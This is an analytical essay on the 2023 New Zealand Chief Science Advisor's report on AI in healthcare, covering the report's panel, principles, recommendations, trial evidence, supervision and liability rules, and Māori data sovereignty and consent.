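# Juliet Gerrard's 2023 report on artificial intelligence in New Zealand healthcare

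## Who asked for the report, who wrote it and who was consulted

Prime Minister Chris Hipkins requested *Capturing the benefits of AI in healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023), a report on how New Zealand's health system could use artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor (OPMCSA) produced it under Juliet Gerrard, then the Chief Science Advisor. The report contains 17 principles for using AI in care and 22 recommendations. The full version has 153 pages, and a key-messages version has 45.

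Three public bodies come up throughout. The Ministry of Health (Manatū Hauora) sets health policy. Health New Zealand (Te Whatu Ora) runs the public hospitals and funds much other care; it replaced 20 district health boards in 2022. The same reform created the Māori Health Authority (Te Aka Whai Ora), which was responsible for Māori health.

The Treaty, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, is the 1840 founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown. OPMCSA reads it as giving the Crown (today, in practice, the government) the right to govern and make laws, while Māori kept authority over their own lands, resources and people. Gerrard's team infers from this that the Crown must protect Māori interests, and work with Māori as partners, when it brings AI into hospitals and clinics.

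### The commission

The chief science advisor advises the prime minister on the scientific evidence relevant to policy questions. Gerrard, a professor at the University of Auckland, held the post from July 2018 to 30 June 2024. OPMCSA described the advisor as independent, not a government employee, and free to speak out on important issues. In return, the advisor resigned from all boards and leadership roles and did not apply for New Zealand research funding during the term. The advisor, the prime minister or another minister could initiate a full report. This one began when the prime minister, Hipkins, asked for a new project on AI with a particular focus on healthcare delivery, according to OPMCSA's *Artificial intelligence* page.

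Gerrard's successor, John Roche, is a public servant. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) dates his appointment to May 2025, almost a year after Gerrard left. In an interview with 1News (2025), Roche described his two predecessors as "almost independent contractors" on loan from universities, though he saw no difference in how frank the advice could be.

By August 2023 the office had completed the second version of its *Terms of Reference* (2023), which is annexed in full to the report. The terms set two tasks. The first was a scan of expertise in New Zealand, covering researchers, businesses and consumers. The second was a "deep dive" into the opportunities and challenges of AI in healthcare, ending in a short report with recommendations before the election. Healthcare was to be the first of several domains. The office proposed "an opportunities focus", while keeping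 in mind challenges in areas such as the workforce and medical ethics. It also wanted to know where existing regulation could and could not work before anyone added more.

The panel of experts first met on 29 June 2023, and the general election was on 14 October. Gerrard and her co-chair write in the foreword that the team worked "at pace" to have draft recommendations ready before the vote. The official record lists delivery to the government as "pre-election (October 2023)", but the first version of the full document is dated 20 October, six days after the election. Ministers probably received the draft recommendations before polling day and the complete text later.

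Hipkins's Labour Party lost the 2023 general election, and a coalition led by Christopher Luxon of the National Party took office. Less than three weeks later, on 15 December 2023, OPMCSA published the report. The new government would therefore have to act on recommendations that its predecessor had requested.

### The panel and its interests

Gerrard shared the chair with Ian Town, chief science advisor to the Ministry of Health, who had led the group giving technical advice on Covid-19 vaccines. There were seven other members:

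- Ali Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington
- Michael Witbrock, an AI researcher at the University of Auckland
- Vithya Yogarajan, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland
- James Maclaurin, a philosopher at the University of Otago's Centre for AI and Public Policy
- Karaitiana Taiuru, a consultant who works on Māori data and on tikanga, meaning Māori customary practice and the values behind it
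- Megan Tapsell of the AI Forum, an association of New Zealand organisations with an interest in AI
- Robyn Whittaker, of Health New Zealand and the University of Auckland's School of Population Health

Maclaurin and Taiuru drew up the principles. The named authors are Gerrard, Town and three analysts: Rebecca Benson, whose background is in social science, Emma Brown, an engineer, and Carolle Varughese, who trained in public policy and physics.

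Four members disclosed interests in footnotes to the panel list. Knott was working on a commercial contract with Soul Machines, an Auckland company that makes animated "digital people" that talk with users. Witbrock owned a small amount of stock in Volpara, a Wellington company whose software measures breast density on mammograms, and in the device maker Fisher & Paykel Healthcare. Tapsell sat on the board of Frontline Diagnostics. Whittaker listed two research affiliations and her role as chair of the National AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group, which reviews proposals to use AI within Health New Zealand.

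The full report includes case studies of Volpara and Soul Machines. The panel discussed Volpara in July as a large case study that would include "lessons learned along the way". The published minutes are too brief to show how the panel compared possible case studies.

Two members also worked for agencies that were asked to carry out some of the recommendations: Town at the ministry and Whittaker at Health New Zealand. The panel therefore knew first-hand what the agencies were already planning, but the report is also partly an insider's view of them.

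### Whom the panel heard

Besides the panel, the project had a reference group of academics, entrepreneurs, industry experts and officials. The list has about 130 entries, all of them individuals except the AI Forum, the Artificial Intelligence Researchers Association, the Privacy Foundation, the long-running study Growing Up in New Zealand, and Whittaker's advisory group. Some of the individuals, including Ralph Highnam of Volpara, ran or had founded companies that appear in the case studies. OPMCSA explains that some suggestions conflicted, that the team could not use them all, and that thanking people "in no way indicates their endorsement of the project itself".

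A few of these people spoke to the panel. At its second meeting, in July, it heard from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Ehsan Vaghefi, whose company Toku Eyes uses AI to read retinal scans. According to OPMCSA's minutes of the meeting (2023), the discussion with Horvitz focused on how to evaluate tools like GPT that allow open-ended exchanges with users. The final report includes one point from that discussion as a principle, that the comparison should be with likely outcomes rather than ideal ones.

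The panel heard patients' views mostly through research. At the first meeting, members agreed to add a consumer perspective, particularly a Māori one, to the terms of reference. In August, Rosie Dobson presented two published studies of what patients think about the use of their health information. OPMCSA's minutes of the August meeting (2023) list patients' conditions for that use: secure storage, removal of identifying details, no harm, and good oversight with a clinician involved. Patients were less comfortable when commercial companies or other third parties, including universities, were involved. None of the five organisations in the reference group is a patient organisation, and in July the panel had noted that proper engagement with Māori, Pacific, mental health and patient advocates was still necessary.

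Two speakers at the same August meeting differed on how urgent AI was. Leigh Donoghue, who was in charge of data and digital services at Health New Zealand, argued that the country could not win a salary war for health workers and needed AI to supplement the ones it had. Enrico Coiera, founder of the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, was more wary. He pointed to risks to patient confidentiality and the lack of a model for evaluating generative AI, and noted that the Australian state of Victoria strongly advised against using it in healthcare settings.

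On balance the panel leaned towards Donoghue's side. In July members had worried that the draft dwelt on risk, and that focusing only on risk would leave the country "vulnerable to not taking any opportunities". In August they asked the writers to put opportunities first in the key messages, and they agreed on the title. The emphasis on benefits began with the terms of reference, and the panel reinforced it during drafting. Nobody on the project set out to measure whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so the title should not be read as a finding that they do. The report warns that economic evaluations of AI tools are rare and that headline estimates of savings may not apply to New Zealand.

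### Scope and definitions

The report covers healthcare delivery, and its recommendations look no more than five years ahead because the team expected both AI and the health system to need reassessment by then. The terms of reference exclude the macroeconomic effects of AI, existential threats and "civilisation level impacts". They also exclude the intersection of AI with mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge). According to OPMCSA's minutes of the first panel meeting (2023), this was because the panel was waiting for the outcome of Wai 262, a claim that six Māori brought in 1991 to protect Māori knowledge and other taonga (treasured things).

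The team also left artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of the report's scope. Most definitions describe AGI as AI that can match or beat people across cognitive work in general. The team cites estimates that it will arrive in anywhere from two years to two decades, and attributes the range to differing definitions and differing confidence in the technology. It excluded AGI because, it says, none of this changes the opportunities open to the health system now and in the near future, or the steps needed to realise them. It concedes that over a longer period AGI could bring opportunities that nobody can yet envision and new questions about safe adoption.

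That reasoning is sound if AGI is ten or twenty years away. It is weaker if AGI is two years away, the short end of the team's own range, because that falls well within a five-year plan. The only provision for that case is indirect, through regular scans of new technology and a yearly review of the principles.

The team chose a broad working definition of AI, as technologies that simulate the human ability "to learn, reason, self-correct, and create new content". They distinguished two kinds of system within it, and much of the report's later argument about safety depends on this distinction.

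Predictive AI learns to map inputs to outputs from labelled examples, such as scans that experts have marked as showing a disease or not. Developers then test the system on a separate set of examples, comparing its answers with those of a human expert or, better, with what happened to the patient, and report its accuracy as a percentage. The most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain.

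Generative AI learns from many patterns, such as text or images, and then produces or completes patterns of the same kind. Much of this learning needs no human labels. ChatGPT, the team's example, learned by predicting the next word in its training texts and comparing each prediction with the actual word. Users can prompt such a system to do almost any task, so no single test set covers everything it may do. The team writes that in 2023 there were no established ways to evaluate these systems in real-world tasks, and that they sometimes gave credible but wrong answers.

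The distinction is useful but loose, and the team calls it "broad, informal, and certainly not exhaustive". As late as the end of August, the panel still considered the definitions incomplete and gave four members until that Friday to finish them. The published definitions are still somewhat loose. Predictive AI is defined to include statistical methods as old as linear regression. The tool in the first case study meets that definition, because it used 13 variables and a logistic regression to estimate a Covid-19 patient's risk of hospitalisation or death, yet the case study comes with the comment that "AI was not used".

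### A general practice in 2035

The report opens with a short piece of fiction about Jade, a general practitioner (GP) in Auckland in 2035. Her grandfather, also a GP, was burnt out and retired early in the 2020s, but Jade has time for lunch. Most of her patients have already had a preliminary consultation with an AI module on their phones, and many share readings from a smartwatch. The software suggests treatments, books appointments and summarises research. It also analyses a cough over a video link and estimates an 85% chance of Covid-19. Jade and a nurse practitioner, Colin, spend their time talking to people.

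Consent gets more attention in the story than technology does. Hēmi decides to share general risk factors with his whānau, or extended family. His wife Ngahuia has been reluctant to share such data and gets her care anyway. Akshita, who has little trust in government, goes home to think about it. What the story lacks is a mistake. No tool in it gives bad advice, and the nearest thing to trouble is a patient's file that the software marks as uncertain, for which Jade sets aside twenty minutes the next day. As a statement of what the team hoped for it is clear enough, but it offers no help with the harder question of what happens when the software is confident and wrong. (The name stuck: at a symposium in April 2024 a Soul Machines avatar, "Dr Jade", presented the report.)

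### The principles and recommendations in outline

The draft the panel discussed in August had 12 principles, and the final text has 17. The executive summary puts them in five themes, but the principles are in six lettered groups.

| Group | Principles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A. The Treaty and tikanga Māori | 1–4 | Māori authority, data and health |
| B. Safe and effective AI | 5–6 | Assessment of tools |
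| C. AI for equity | 7–9 | Disadvantaged groups and bias |
| D. Effective control of AI | 10 | Human supervision |
| E. Evaluated and trusted AI | 11–14 | Audit, openness and data security |
| F. Responsible AI | 15–17 | Responsibility and liability |

The 22 recommendations fall under eight themes, in no order of importance. Nearly all have a short-term part, for the first one to two years, and a mid-term part, for years two to five. The table lists the main tasks.

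| Theme | Recommendations | 1–2 years | 2–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping the landscape | 1–5 | Survey clinical needs, laws, skills and research | Monitor needs and check that laws still fit |
| 2. The human element of care | 6–7 | Gauge staff and public comfort; decide which tools need supervision | Track changes in trust |
| 3. Enabling adoption | 8–9 | Adopt principles, evaluation processes and liability rules | Make tools with proven gains standard practice |
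| 4. Confidence and trust | 10–12 | Plan communication, training and consent | Measure confidence; continue training |
| 5. Tackling inequity | 13 | Require an equity and bias assessment before launch | Evaluate the effect on equity |
| 6. Te ao Māori (the Māori world) | 14–16 | Build frameworks and workforce with Māori partners | Evaluate results against Treaty principles |
| 7. Data and systems | 17–18 | Fill data gaps; set rules for access | Keep measuring data quality |
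| 8. Future opportunities | 19–22 | Fund research; plan a national research centre | Monitor the centre; maintain networks |

Many of the report's 22 recommendations call for more knowledge. Seven begin with "Understand", and an eighth is for agencies to "develop an understanding" of the human elements of care. This is not surprising in a document that was written in about four months and that Gerrard and Town present as a basis for discussion among policy writers and decision-makers. The report also assigns work tentatively. In August the panel had the writers move the names of all recommended agencies into a separate column of "considerations", where the usual wording is that a task "could be undertaken by" a particular body. In an April 2024 column, *Capturing the benefits of AI in healthcare*, Town wrote that people from government, academia and industry had recently discussed the recommendations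 at a workshop and symposium, and that the key points they reached would "help inform the next steps".

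## When AI may be used in care, and who answers for its errors

The case for using AI in New Zealand's hospitals and clinics begins with a staff shortage. In July 2023 the national health system had roughly 8,000 vacancies. The year before, 93% of doctors surveyed said there was "definitely" a workforce crisis, and a 2019 study found that one in three nurses planned to leave their roles within a year. OPMCSA also points to an ageing population, more chronic disease, long waits for some treatments and little prospect of a much larger budget. Given these pressures, Leigh Donoghue argued to the panel that AI should supplement the country's existing staff.

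Principles 6 and 9 set out how to judge whether an AI tool should be adopted. Under principle 6, assessors compare the tool with the alternatives available within New Zealand's health system. Under principle 9, they judge whether a use is permissible against the care that people are likely to receive, not an ideal level of care. For example, a rural patient might wait months for a specialist to read a retinal scan. A tool that is somewhat less accurate than the specialist may still save that patient's sight by reading the scan sooner. A regulator who refuses the tool until it matches the specialist also does harm, although that harm goes unreported.

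This is a good argument, but the test has drawbacks. It sets the lowest bar for people who get the worst care now, so a tool that would fail in a well-served suburb could pass in a district without a specialist. It also treats current staffing as fixed, though a government could change it. And anyone applying the test needs to know how often current care goes wrong, which probably nobody has measured for many tasks.

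### Savings and return on investment

OPMCSA lists very large estimates of what AI could save: US$150 billion in 2026, 5–10% of annual US health spending within five years, and, from one study, US$289,643.83 per hospital per day on treatment in ten years' time. The last figure is too precise for a ten-year forecast to inspire confidence. OPMCSA doubts that the estimates apply to New Zealand but found little to replace them. One systematic review found 20 economic evaluations over five years, compared with more than 120,000 studies describing a new AI tool in a single year. Another found enough information in only six of 66 candidate studies.

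OPMCSA therefore prefers to ask about return on investment. The investment is the price of the tool plus indirect costs such as staff training, software updates and the disruption of switching to it. The return includes staff time saved, changes in demand for care, and better and more equal health, which economists can value in money. This approach includes health gains that a count of savings leaves out. It also recognises that a cheaper test could make the whole system more expensive, because hospitals have more patients to treat if a tool finds disease that doctors would have missed.

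OPMCSA acknowledges that part of the return is an assigned value that never reaches a health budget. A tool with an excellent calculated return can therefore still leave a hospital short of cash.

### Evidence from the case studies

The report has 14 case studies, and most of them describe what a product is for. Few measure whether patients did better.

The Covid-19 triage tool is one of the more informative case studies, though OPMCSA concedes it was not AI. It sorted patients by their risk of hospitalisation or death into low (under 10%), medium (10–19%) and high (20% or more). Care teams saw the score on their usual dashboard, with explanations and caveats, and found it especially helpful when they had thousands of cases a day to triage. Some primary care clinicians still preferred their own judgement. The case study is useful evidence of how staff respond to a score, but it gives no accuracy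 figure, and evidence from such a simple model is little help in judging whether a neural network or a chatbot would be safe.

In a simulation of ambulance dispatch, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington cut response times by up to 75% compared with expert-designed rules that approximate what human dispatchers do. Staff at Mercy Radiology, a private practice in Auckland, had a general sense that AI tools made them more efficient, but nobody had formally assessed this.

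The best evidence came from the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, where two radiologists read each scan. Only interim results existed in 2023, and OPMCSA called them promising but too early to support conclusions. That caution was right, because the interim gain in detection was not statistically significant, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

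The trial has since finished, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final analysis in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The trial's main measure was interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. This is a harder test than counting the cancers that screening finds, because a programme can raise that count by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

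| Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | Not significant (P = .052) |
| Cancers found, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 29% more, significant |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% fewer, not significant |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the full-trial detection figures, along with a 44.2% cut in reading work and no significant rise in false positives. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading on interval cancer rate and caught a significantly larger share of the cancers present. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* makes clear that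 the 12% reduction was not proven, although some coverage, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presented it as proven.

These results greatly strengthen OPMCSA's case for one use of AI. A country short of radiologists could get equal or better screening with little more than half the reading work. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, also suggests that the findings may justify using AI to relieve radiologists. New Zealand would still have to check that the software works on its own population. It would also have to treat the extra patients, about 1.4 for every 1,000 women screened.

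In the trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore does not show that software can replace the second radiologist outright, although OPMCSA described it in roughly that way.

### Supervised and unsupervised use

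Principle 10 sets out when a person has to look. Where people supervise an AI tool, it makes three demands:

- Someone must independently check all AI-generated information relevant to treatment before anyone acts on it.
- The supervisor must be competent to make the decision in question, and it must fall within that person's scope of practice.
- Everyone who uses AI in a clinical setting should have training in it, including when a given tool is more or less accurate and how to write good prompts.

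A health organisation may leave a tool unsupervised in a low-risk use only if continuing audit shows that it improves accuracy, equity or patient satisfaction, or that it cuts costs without worsening any of these. In a medium-risk use, audit must show that the tool is "demonstrably more accurate and/or unbiased" than the people it replaces. There is no such exception for high-risk uses, so they presumably always need supervision.

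The principle does not define its risk levels, so the same evidence can lead to different conclusions. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening trial covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists at detecting cancer. If reading mammograms counts as low-risk, that result could be enough to let the software work alone, because it would save money without reducing accuracy. If it counts as medium-risk, the result is not enough, because it does not show that AI is more accurate. Most people would call a missed cancer high-risk, which would make the result irrelevant.

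The rules are also loosely drafted, and read literally they would allow tools that the panel surely didn't mean to allow. The low-risk rule would allow a tool that pleases patients but makes more mistakes, because the proviso against sacrificing accuracy applies only to cost savings. The medium-risk rule uses "and/or", so it would allow a tool that is less biased than doctors but also less accurate.

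Recommendation 7 leaves it to health agencies to decide which tools need supervision. (The web version, the Office of the Prime Minister’s Chief Science Advisor's *Recommendations*, mistakenly repeats the text of recommendation 6 under recommendation 7, so anyone who reads only that page will miss the task.)

OPMCSA argues for allowing some unsupervised use of AI because supervising some low-risk tasks is not worth the cost, and because, as AI becomes more powerful, "we will be less competent at supervising it". The second reason is more important, since a human check helps only while the human can tell good output from bad. Yet principle 10 requires human checks for high-risk decisions, where losing that ability would matter most. If a tool became reliably better than doctors at such a decision, its supervisors would either approve its advice without scrutiny or overrule it when it was right.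 Principle 10 does not address this problem, except through the yearly review that applies to all the principles.

### Audit before and after deployment

Principle 12 bases trust in generative AI on continuing, well-publicised audit of its accuracy, bias, fitness for purpose, privacy, data security and data sovereignty. The idea is that people can measure results over time even if they cannot judge each output. OPMCSA reasons that generative systems are by nature hard to explain, so describing how they work and the vast data they were trained on would reassure nobody. For predictive AI, principle 11 relies instead on representative training data, transparency and human oversight.

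The reasoning behind principle 12 is sound, but it applies equally to much predictive AI, because the best predictive models are also black boxes by OPMCSA's definition. A radiologist cannot follow how a neural network scores a mammogram. The reason to trust the Swedish software is that researchers counted the cancers it helped to find and the ones it missed.

Recommendation 8 calls for formal evaluation before and after a tool goes into use. Where no best practice for evaluation exists, it says health agencies should limit the tool and prevent experimental use outside authorised clinical settings. This applied to generative AI in 2023, which nobody had an established way to audit. Evaluators should also ask whether the health system can cope with the consequences of using a tool, such as more detected cancers.

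OPMCSA cites the Translational Evaluation of Healthcare AI framework (TEHAI), by Sandeep Reddy and colleagues, as an example of what to examine. It covers capability, utility and adoption, each divided into subcomponents that decision-makers score and weight as they see fit. This breadth is useful because a tool can be accurate in the laboratory but useless on a ward. However, letting decision-makers choose the weights is a weakness, since two hospitals could give the same tool identical scores and reach opposite verdicts.

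Evaluation after deployment also matters because software changes, and a hospital that approved one version has not really evaluated the next. *Performance across different versions* compared two releases of the same mammogram reader on past scans. The newer release gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. MASAI used the older release. The change looks like an improvement, but if a screening programme sends scans with a top score to two radiologists, an update could also change whose scans get a second reader.

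### An AI scribe under the principles

The example of an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, shows how the rules work together. OPMCSA expected such assistants in the near future and noted that some already existed, although using them risked breaching the Privacy Commissioner's guidance. Suppose the privacy obstacles are gone and a general practice wants to buy a scribe.

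First, Principle 5 requires the practice to have a policy for assessing the scribe's accuracy, efficacy and safety before use and for continuing to evaluate them afterwards. A sensible assessment would test the scribe on local accents and Māori words. Principle 16 makes the practice, as the health organisation, responsible for the decisions to buy, authorise and audit the scribe.

Principle 10 then applies to each note. A note contains doses, allergies and symptoms that are relevant to treatment, so the GP must check the draft before anyone acts on it, even though OPMCSA lists writing notes among the administrative tasks that AI could take over. The GP is competent to check it because they were in the room. But how independent the check is depends on their memory, and omissions are harder to notice than incorrect statements.

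Suppose a patient says "fifteen milligrams", the AI scribe writes "fifty", and the GP signs the note without noticing the error. Principle 17 makes the GP responsible, because practitioners who supervise AI are responsible for how it works and remain liable for decisions made with its advice. Under principle 16, the practice may also be at fault if it bought a scribe that often confuses numbers or failed to audit it. None of the 17 principles assigns responsibility to the company that made the scribe.

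An AI scribe saves time only if checking a note is quicker than writing one, and it saves more time when the GP reads the note less carefully. A practice that bought the tool to relieve overworked doctors will be tempted to book more patients into the time it expects to save.

OPMCSA considers a separate session of the same AI model a useful way to cross-check its output. It describes a case, from a 2023 book on GPT-4 in medicine, in which the model invented details in a set of medical notes and a separate session then produced a robust critique of the notes. A second session is probably worth having as an extra safeguard, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so it is not really an independent check.

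### Compulsory tools and personal liability

Principle 15 allows a health organisation to require clinicians to use AI as a "practitioner co-pilot" if audit shows it is more accurate than human decision-makers and no more biased. Under Principle 17, those clinicians remain liable. A doctor could therefore be liable for the results of a tool they had to use and had no say in choosing.

This arrangement can be defended because the doctor still makes the final decision, and liability gives the doctor a reason to stay alert. But principle 15 applies only to tools that outperform doctors, so a doctor who overrules one will be wrong more often than right. Every mistaken override would look reckless afterwards, which makes following the tool safer for the doctor, even when the doctor has spotted a real error. OPMCSA asks what should happen when staff ignore AI advice that turns out to be correct,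 and principle 17 does not settle the question.

OPMCSA accepts that some of the principles conflict and calls the tensions useful for framing policy choices. It addresses this tension in recommendation 8, which asks agencies to set liability rules that vary with the application, the level of supervision and the risk, and to establish criteria for insurance. Until agencies write those rules, principle 17 puts most of the burden on the individual practitioner. The principle barely covers unsupervised tools, where responsibility would presumably fall on the organisation because no practitioner is supervising.

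The pressure to defer to the tool adds to automation bias, people's existing tendency to accept an automated system's judgement even when it is wrong, often because they have stopped examining its output critically. OPMCSA sees a real danger of this among both students and doctors when generative AI is "good enough most of the time". It suggests learning from airlines, where pilots' continuing certification includes deliberate measures against over-reliance on the autopilot.

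None of the 22 recommendations takes up that suggestion. Recommendation 8 would instead make automation the default once evaluations after deployment show clear efficiency improvements, unless there is a compelling reason against it. Efficiency, rather than accuracy or safety, triggers the change. That is reasonable for appointment reminders, but a tool whose output clinicians have to check would spread widely before anyone knew whether they were still catching its errors.

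The Swedish trial is somewhat reassuring. If radiologists in the AI group had relied too heavily on the software's assessment of each scan, they should have missed more cancers, but they did not. However, the trial measured the combined result, not how radiologists behaved when the software was wrong. Reading a mammogram is also a narrow task with a definite answer, so the finding may not hold for a GP checking a page of fluent text.

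### Training and trust

Principle 10 makes training part of supervised use, but recommendation 11 mostly covers preparation for that training. In the first two years, agencies would survey the workforce, work out what skills it needs, and consult universities and accreditation bodies. If hospitals adopt AI tools in the meantime, staff will be supervising them before the courses exist. Training also takes staff time away from patients, and the shortage of staff time is the reason for bringing AI into the health system.

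OPMCSA knew of no study of New Zealand clinicians' trust in AI. The clinicians it spoke to fell into three groups. Some had low trust and were reluctant to consider AI tools. Others were open-minded but mostly not yet using them. The rest were enthusiasts, who generally believed that AI offered a higher standard of care. OPMCSA does not say how many belonged to each group.

In a 2023 survey of 31 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 31% of New Zealand respondents expected that increased use of AI would improve people's health within three to five years, compared with an average of 39% across the countries. OPMCSA warns that the samples may not be representative and that the survey was not about health services. The survey supports only the conclusion that New Zealanders were less hopeful than average.

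In Recommendation 6, OPMCSA asks agencies to find out which uses of AI patients and staff are comfortable with, since a patient may accept AI for scheduling but want to know if it read a scan. OPMCSA also calls for a strategy to tell the public about the benefits and risks of consulting generative AI instead of a health professional (Principle 14), and a communication strategy to build awareness of AI and confidence in it (Recommendation 10).

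Confidence is an odd goal for a workforce that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, because enthusiastic clinicians may sign whatever a tool produces, although sceptical ones may refuse a tool that would help patients. The most useful part of recommendation 10 is its proposal to tell people that errors are inevitable, what kinds occur and how often, and how the rate compares with care that does not use AI. A clinician with those figures would know when to rely on a tool and when to check its output.

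## Who controls health data, and what Māori are owed

Developers need patient records to build an AI tool, and hospitals need them to check that it works on New Zealanders. The first four principles, by James Maclaurin and Karaitiana Taiuru, cover the authority Māori should have over these tools and their data, and what Māori should gain from them.

- Principle 1, mana whakahaere (stewardship), treats Māori data as taonga. Rights in the data belong to individuals and also to whānau, hapū (kinship groups), iwi (tribes) and Māori organisations.
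- Principle 2 puts Māori leadership, decision-making and governance into every AI system, from its inception through design and release to monitoring.
- Principle 3, mana motuhake (self-determination), affirms the right of Māori to exercise authority over their own lives and to live by Māori values and practices.
- Principle 4, mana tangata, commits AI systems to supporting equity in health and disability outcomes for Māori.

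Principle 1 also makes the data subject to Māori data sovereignty, meaning the inherent rights and interests Māori have in the collection, ownership and use of data about or from them.

Principle 2 is the most demanding because it applies to all AI systems. A hospital cannot add Māori leadership to the inception of a product that a foreign company has already finished, so a literal reading would rule out most imported software, including the mammogram reader in the Swedish trial. A workable version would give Māori authority over the stages that New Zealand controls, such as the decision to buy, testing on local patients and monitoring. Principle 3 is harder to apply to a purchase because it does not mention AI. It probably matters most for patients who would rather see a person face to face. OPMCSA thinks the health system should try to accommodate that preference without giving these patients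 worse care.

OPMCSA acknowledges that finding solutions for Māori as Treaty partners was beyond the report's scope and "beyond the mandate of its authors". Recommendations 14 to 16 leave that work to agencies, which would develop frameworks with iwi, hapū, whānau and Māori organisations, establish the principles of Māori data sovereignty, and train more Māori in data science, healthcare and governance. This leaves a gap, because principle 1 makes data subject to rules that others would work out under recommendation 15. The next government abolished the Māori Health Authority, one of the bodies suggested for overseeing the work.

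### The grounds for Māori authority over data

OPMCSA bases what Māori are owed mainly on the Treaty. It cites a 1987 court case for the duty of both Treaty partners to act reasonably and in good faith. It also cites a 2022 Supreme Court judgment that recognised tikanga as part of the common law, and concludes that agencies should keep considering which tikanga apply to Māori data.

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which New Zealand has supported since 2010, recognises collective rights. OPMCSA makes the modest claim that Māori data sovereignty is "consistent with" those rights. The declaration does not bind governments as a treaty would.

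The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, provides more specific support. In its Wai 2522 inquiry into a trans-Pacific trade agreement, the Tribunal found that data can record mātauranga Māori, which is a taonga, and that mātauranga can generate data. It did not determine whether all data are taonga. OPMCSA argues that the potential for data to be taonga is enough to oblige the Crown to protect Māori rights and interests.

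Principle 1 goes further than the Tribunal did, because it calls all Māori data taonga. A recording of an elder describing traditional remedies clearly holds mātauranga, but it is less obvious that a potassium level from a blood test does, and health AI largely uses data like the blood test. The principle may still be right, but the Tribunal's finding does not establish it.

Principle 4 has firmer support. In a separate inquiry into health services, the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty by failing to address persistent Māori health inequities and failing to give effect to Māori authority. The duty to improve outcomes therefore doesn't depend on whether a blood test is a taonga. The Tribunal also found that detailed data on Māori health were hard to get and often did not exist.

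Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, released a governance model in 2023 that is the most practical of the sources. It came from a partnership between the Data Iwi Leaders Group and the government's statistics agency, with more than two years of consultation. The model defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge "about, from or connected to Māori", including data about places and the environment. Nearly every large health data set in New Zealand includes Māori patients and therefore contains Māori data under this definition.

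### Individual and collective rights

New Zealand's health privacy rules protect the individual, whereas Te Kāhui Raraunga emphasises the rights of the group. The difference matters most once a hospital removes names and other identifying details from its records. Removing those details largely protects individual patients' privacy, although OPMCSA warns that AI may make it easier to work out who the patients are.

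Some people consulted for the report considered that de-identified data still has a whakapapa, or genealogy, connecting it to the people it came from, and that those who collect, handle or store it should follow appropriate tikanga. There is also a practical argument for this view, because a company could use anonymous records to draw conclusions about everyone in an iwi, such as their risk of diabetes. Protecting the privacy of individuals does little to prevent this.

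Collective rights are difficult to apply when members of a group disagree. A Māori patient may want to give data to a cancer study that their iwi opposes, or may have little contact with the iwi. OPMCSA heard that Māori were still working through the tension between individual and collective rights among themselves, so the dispute is not only between Māori and the government.

### Consent

The Health Information Privacy Code already allows providers to use data from patient care to inform public health and health services. OPMCSA thinks that building AI tools raises new questions, especially if data leave the health system, and it suggests two ways to handle large numbers of consent requests. With dynamic consent, patients use an online platform to give permission, change their preferences and respond to requests to reuse their data. Meta-consent covers past and future uses, and lets patients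 agree or refuse in general terms instead of answering each request.

Recommendation 12 is that agencies work out a framework for dynamic consent, which would give patients more control than a form they sign once. But if a patient withdraws consent after a model has been trained on their record, deleting the record doesn't change the model. The developer would have to retrain it without that record.

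Both systems also rely on individual consent. Recommendation 17 lists the effect of individual consent on whānau and communities as something a data strategy could consider, but doesn't propose how to handle it. If an iwi agrees to a project and one member refuses, the hospital can leave out that member's record, but if the member agrees and the iwi refuses, one decision has to override the other. In the story about Jade's practice in 2035, the individual's choice prevails, since each patient can opt in or out of sharing data with their iwi. In the same story, Sheila's family declines to share data among relatives, but she can still use her own genetic information to plan her breast screening.

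Patients have a right to informed consent for any treatment, and OPMCSA asks whether every use of AI, including note-taking, should require their consent. It also asks how hospitals would accommodate a refusal once AI is a standard part of care, and how far anyone can validly consent to a system that nobody can explain. It warns against any process in which patients risk going untreated unless they sign away their information.

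### Federated learning

Federated learning would let developers train a model without pooling patient records. A central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes and sends out an improved version, and the cycle repeats. Because the records stay at the hospitals, there is no central store for a hacker to steal.

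OPMCSA suggests that this could be consistent with Māori data sovereignty, though it notes that research is at an early stage. The method could give a Māori health provider leverage, because a provider that holds its own records can refuse to join the next round of training. But keeping the records in place does not determine who may use the finished model or who profits from it. If de-identified data keeps its whakapapa, a model trained on Māori records may have whakapapa too.

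### Access for developers and benefits for Māori

Local developers told OPMCSA that New Zealand health data was already too hard to get, and some found it harder than in other countries. External developers had no set process for requesting it. Yet one person consulted described the records of BreastScreen Aotearoa, the national breast screening programme, as some of the richest in the world. They include every mammogram since the programme began.

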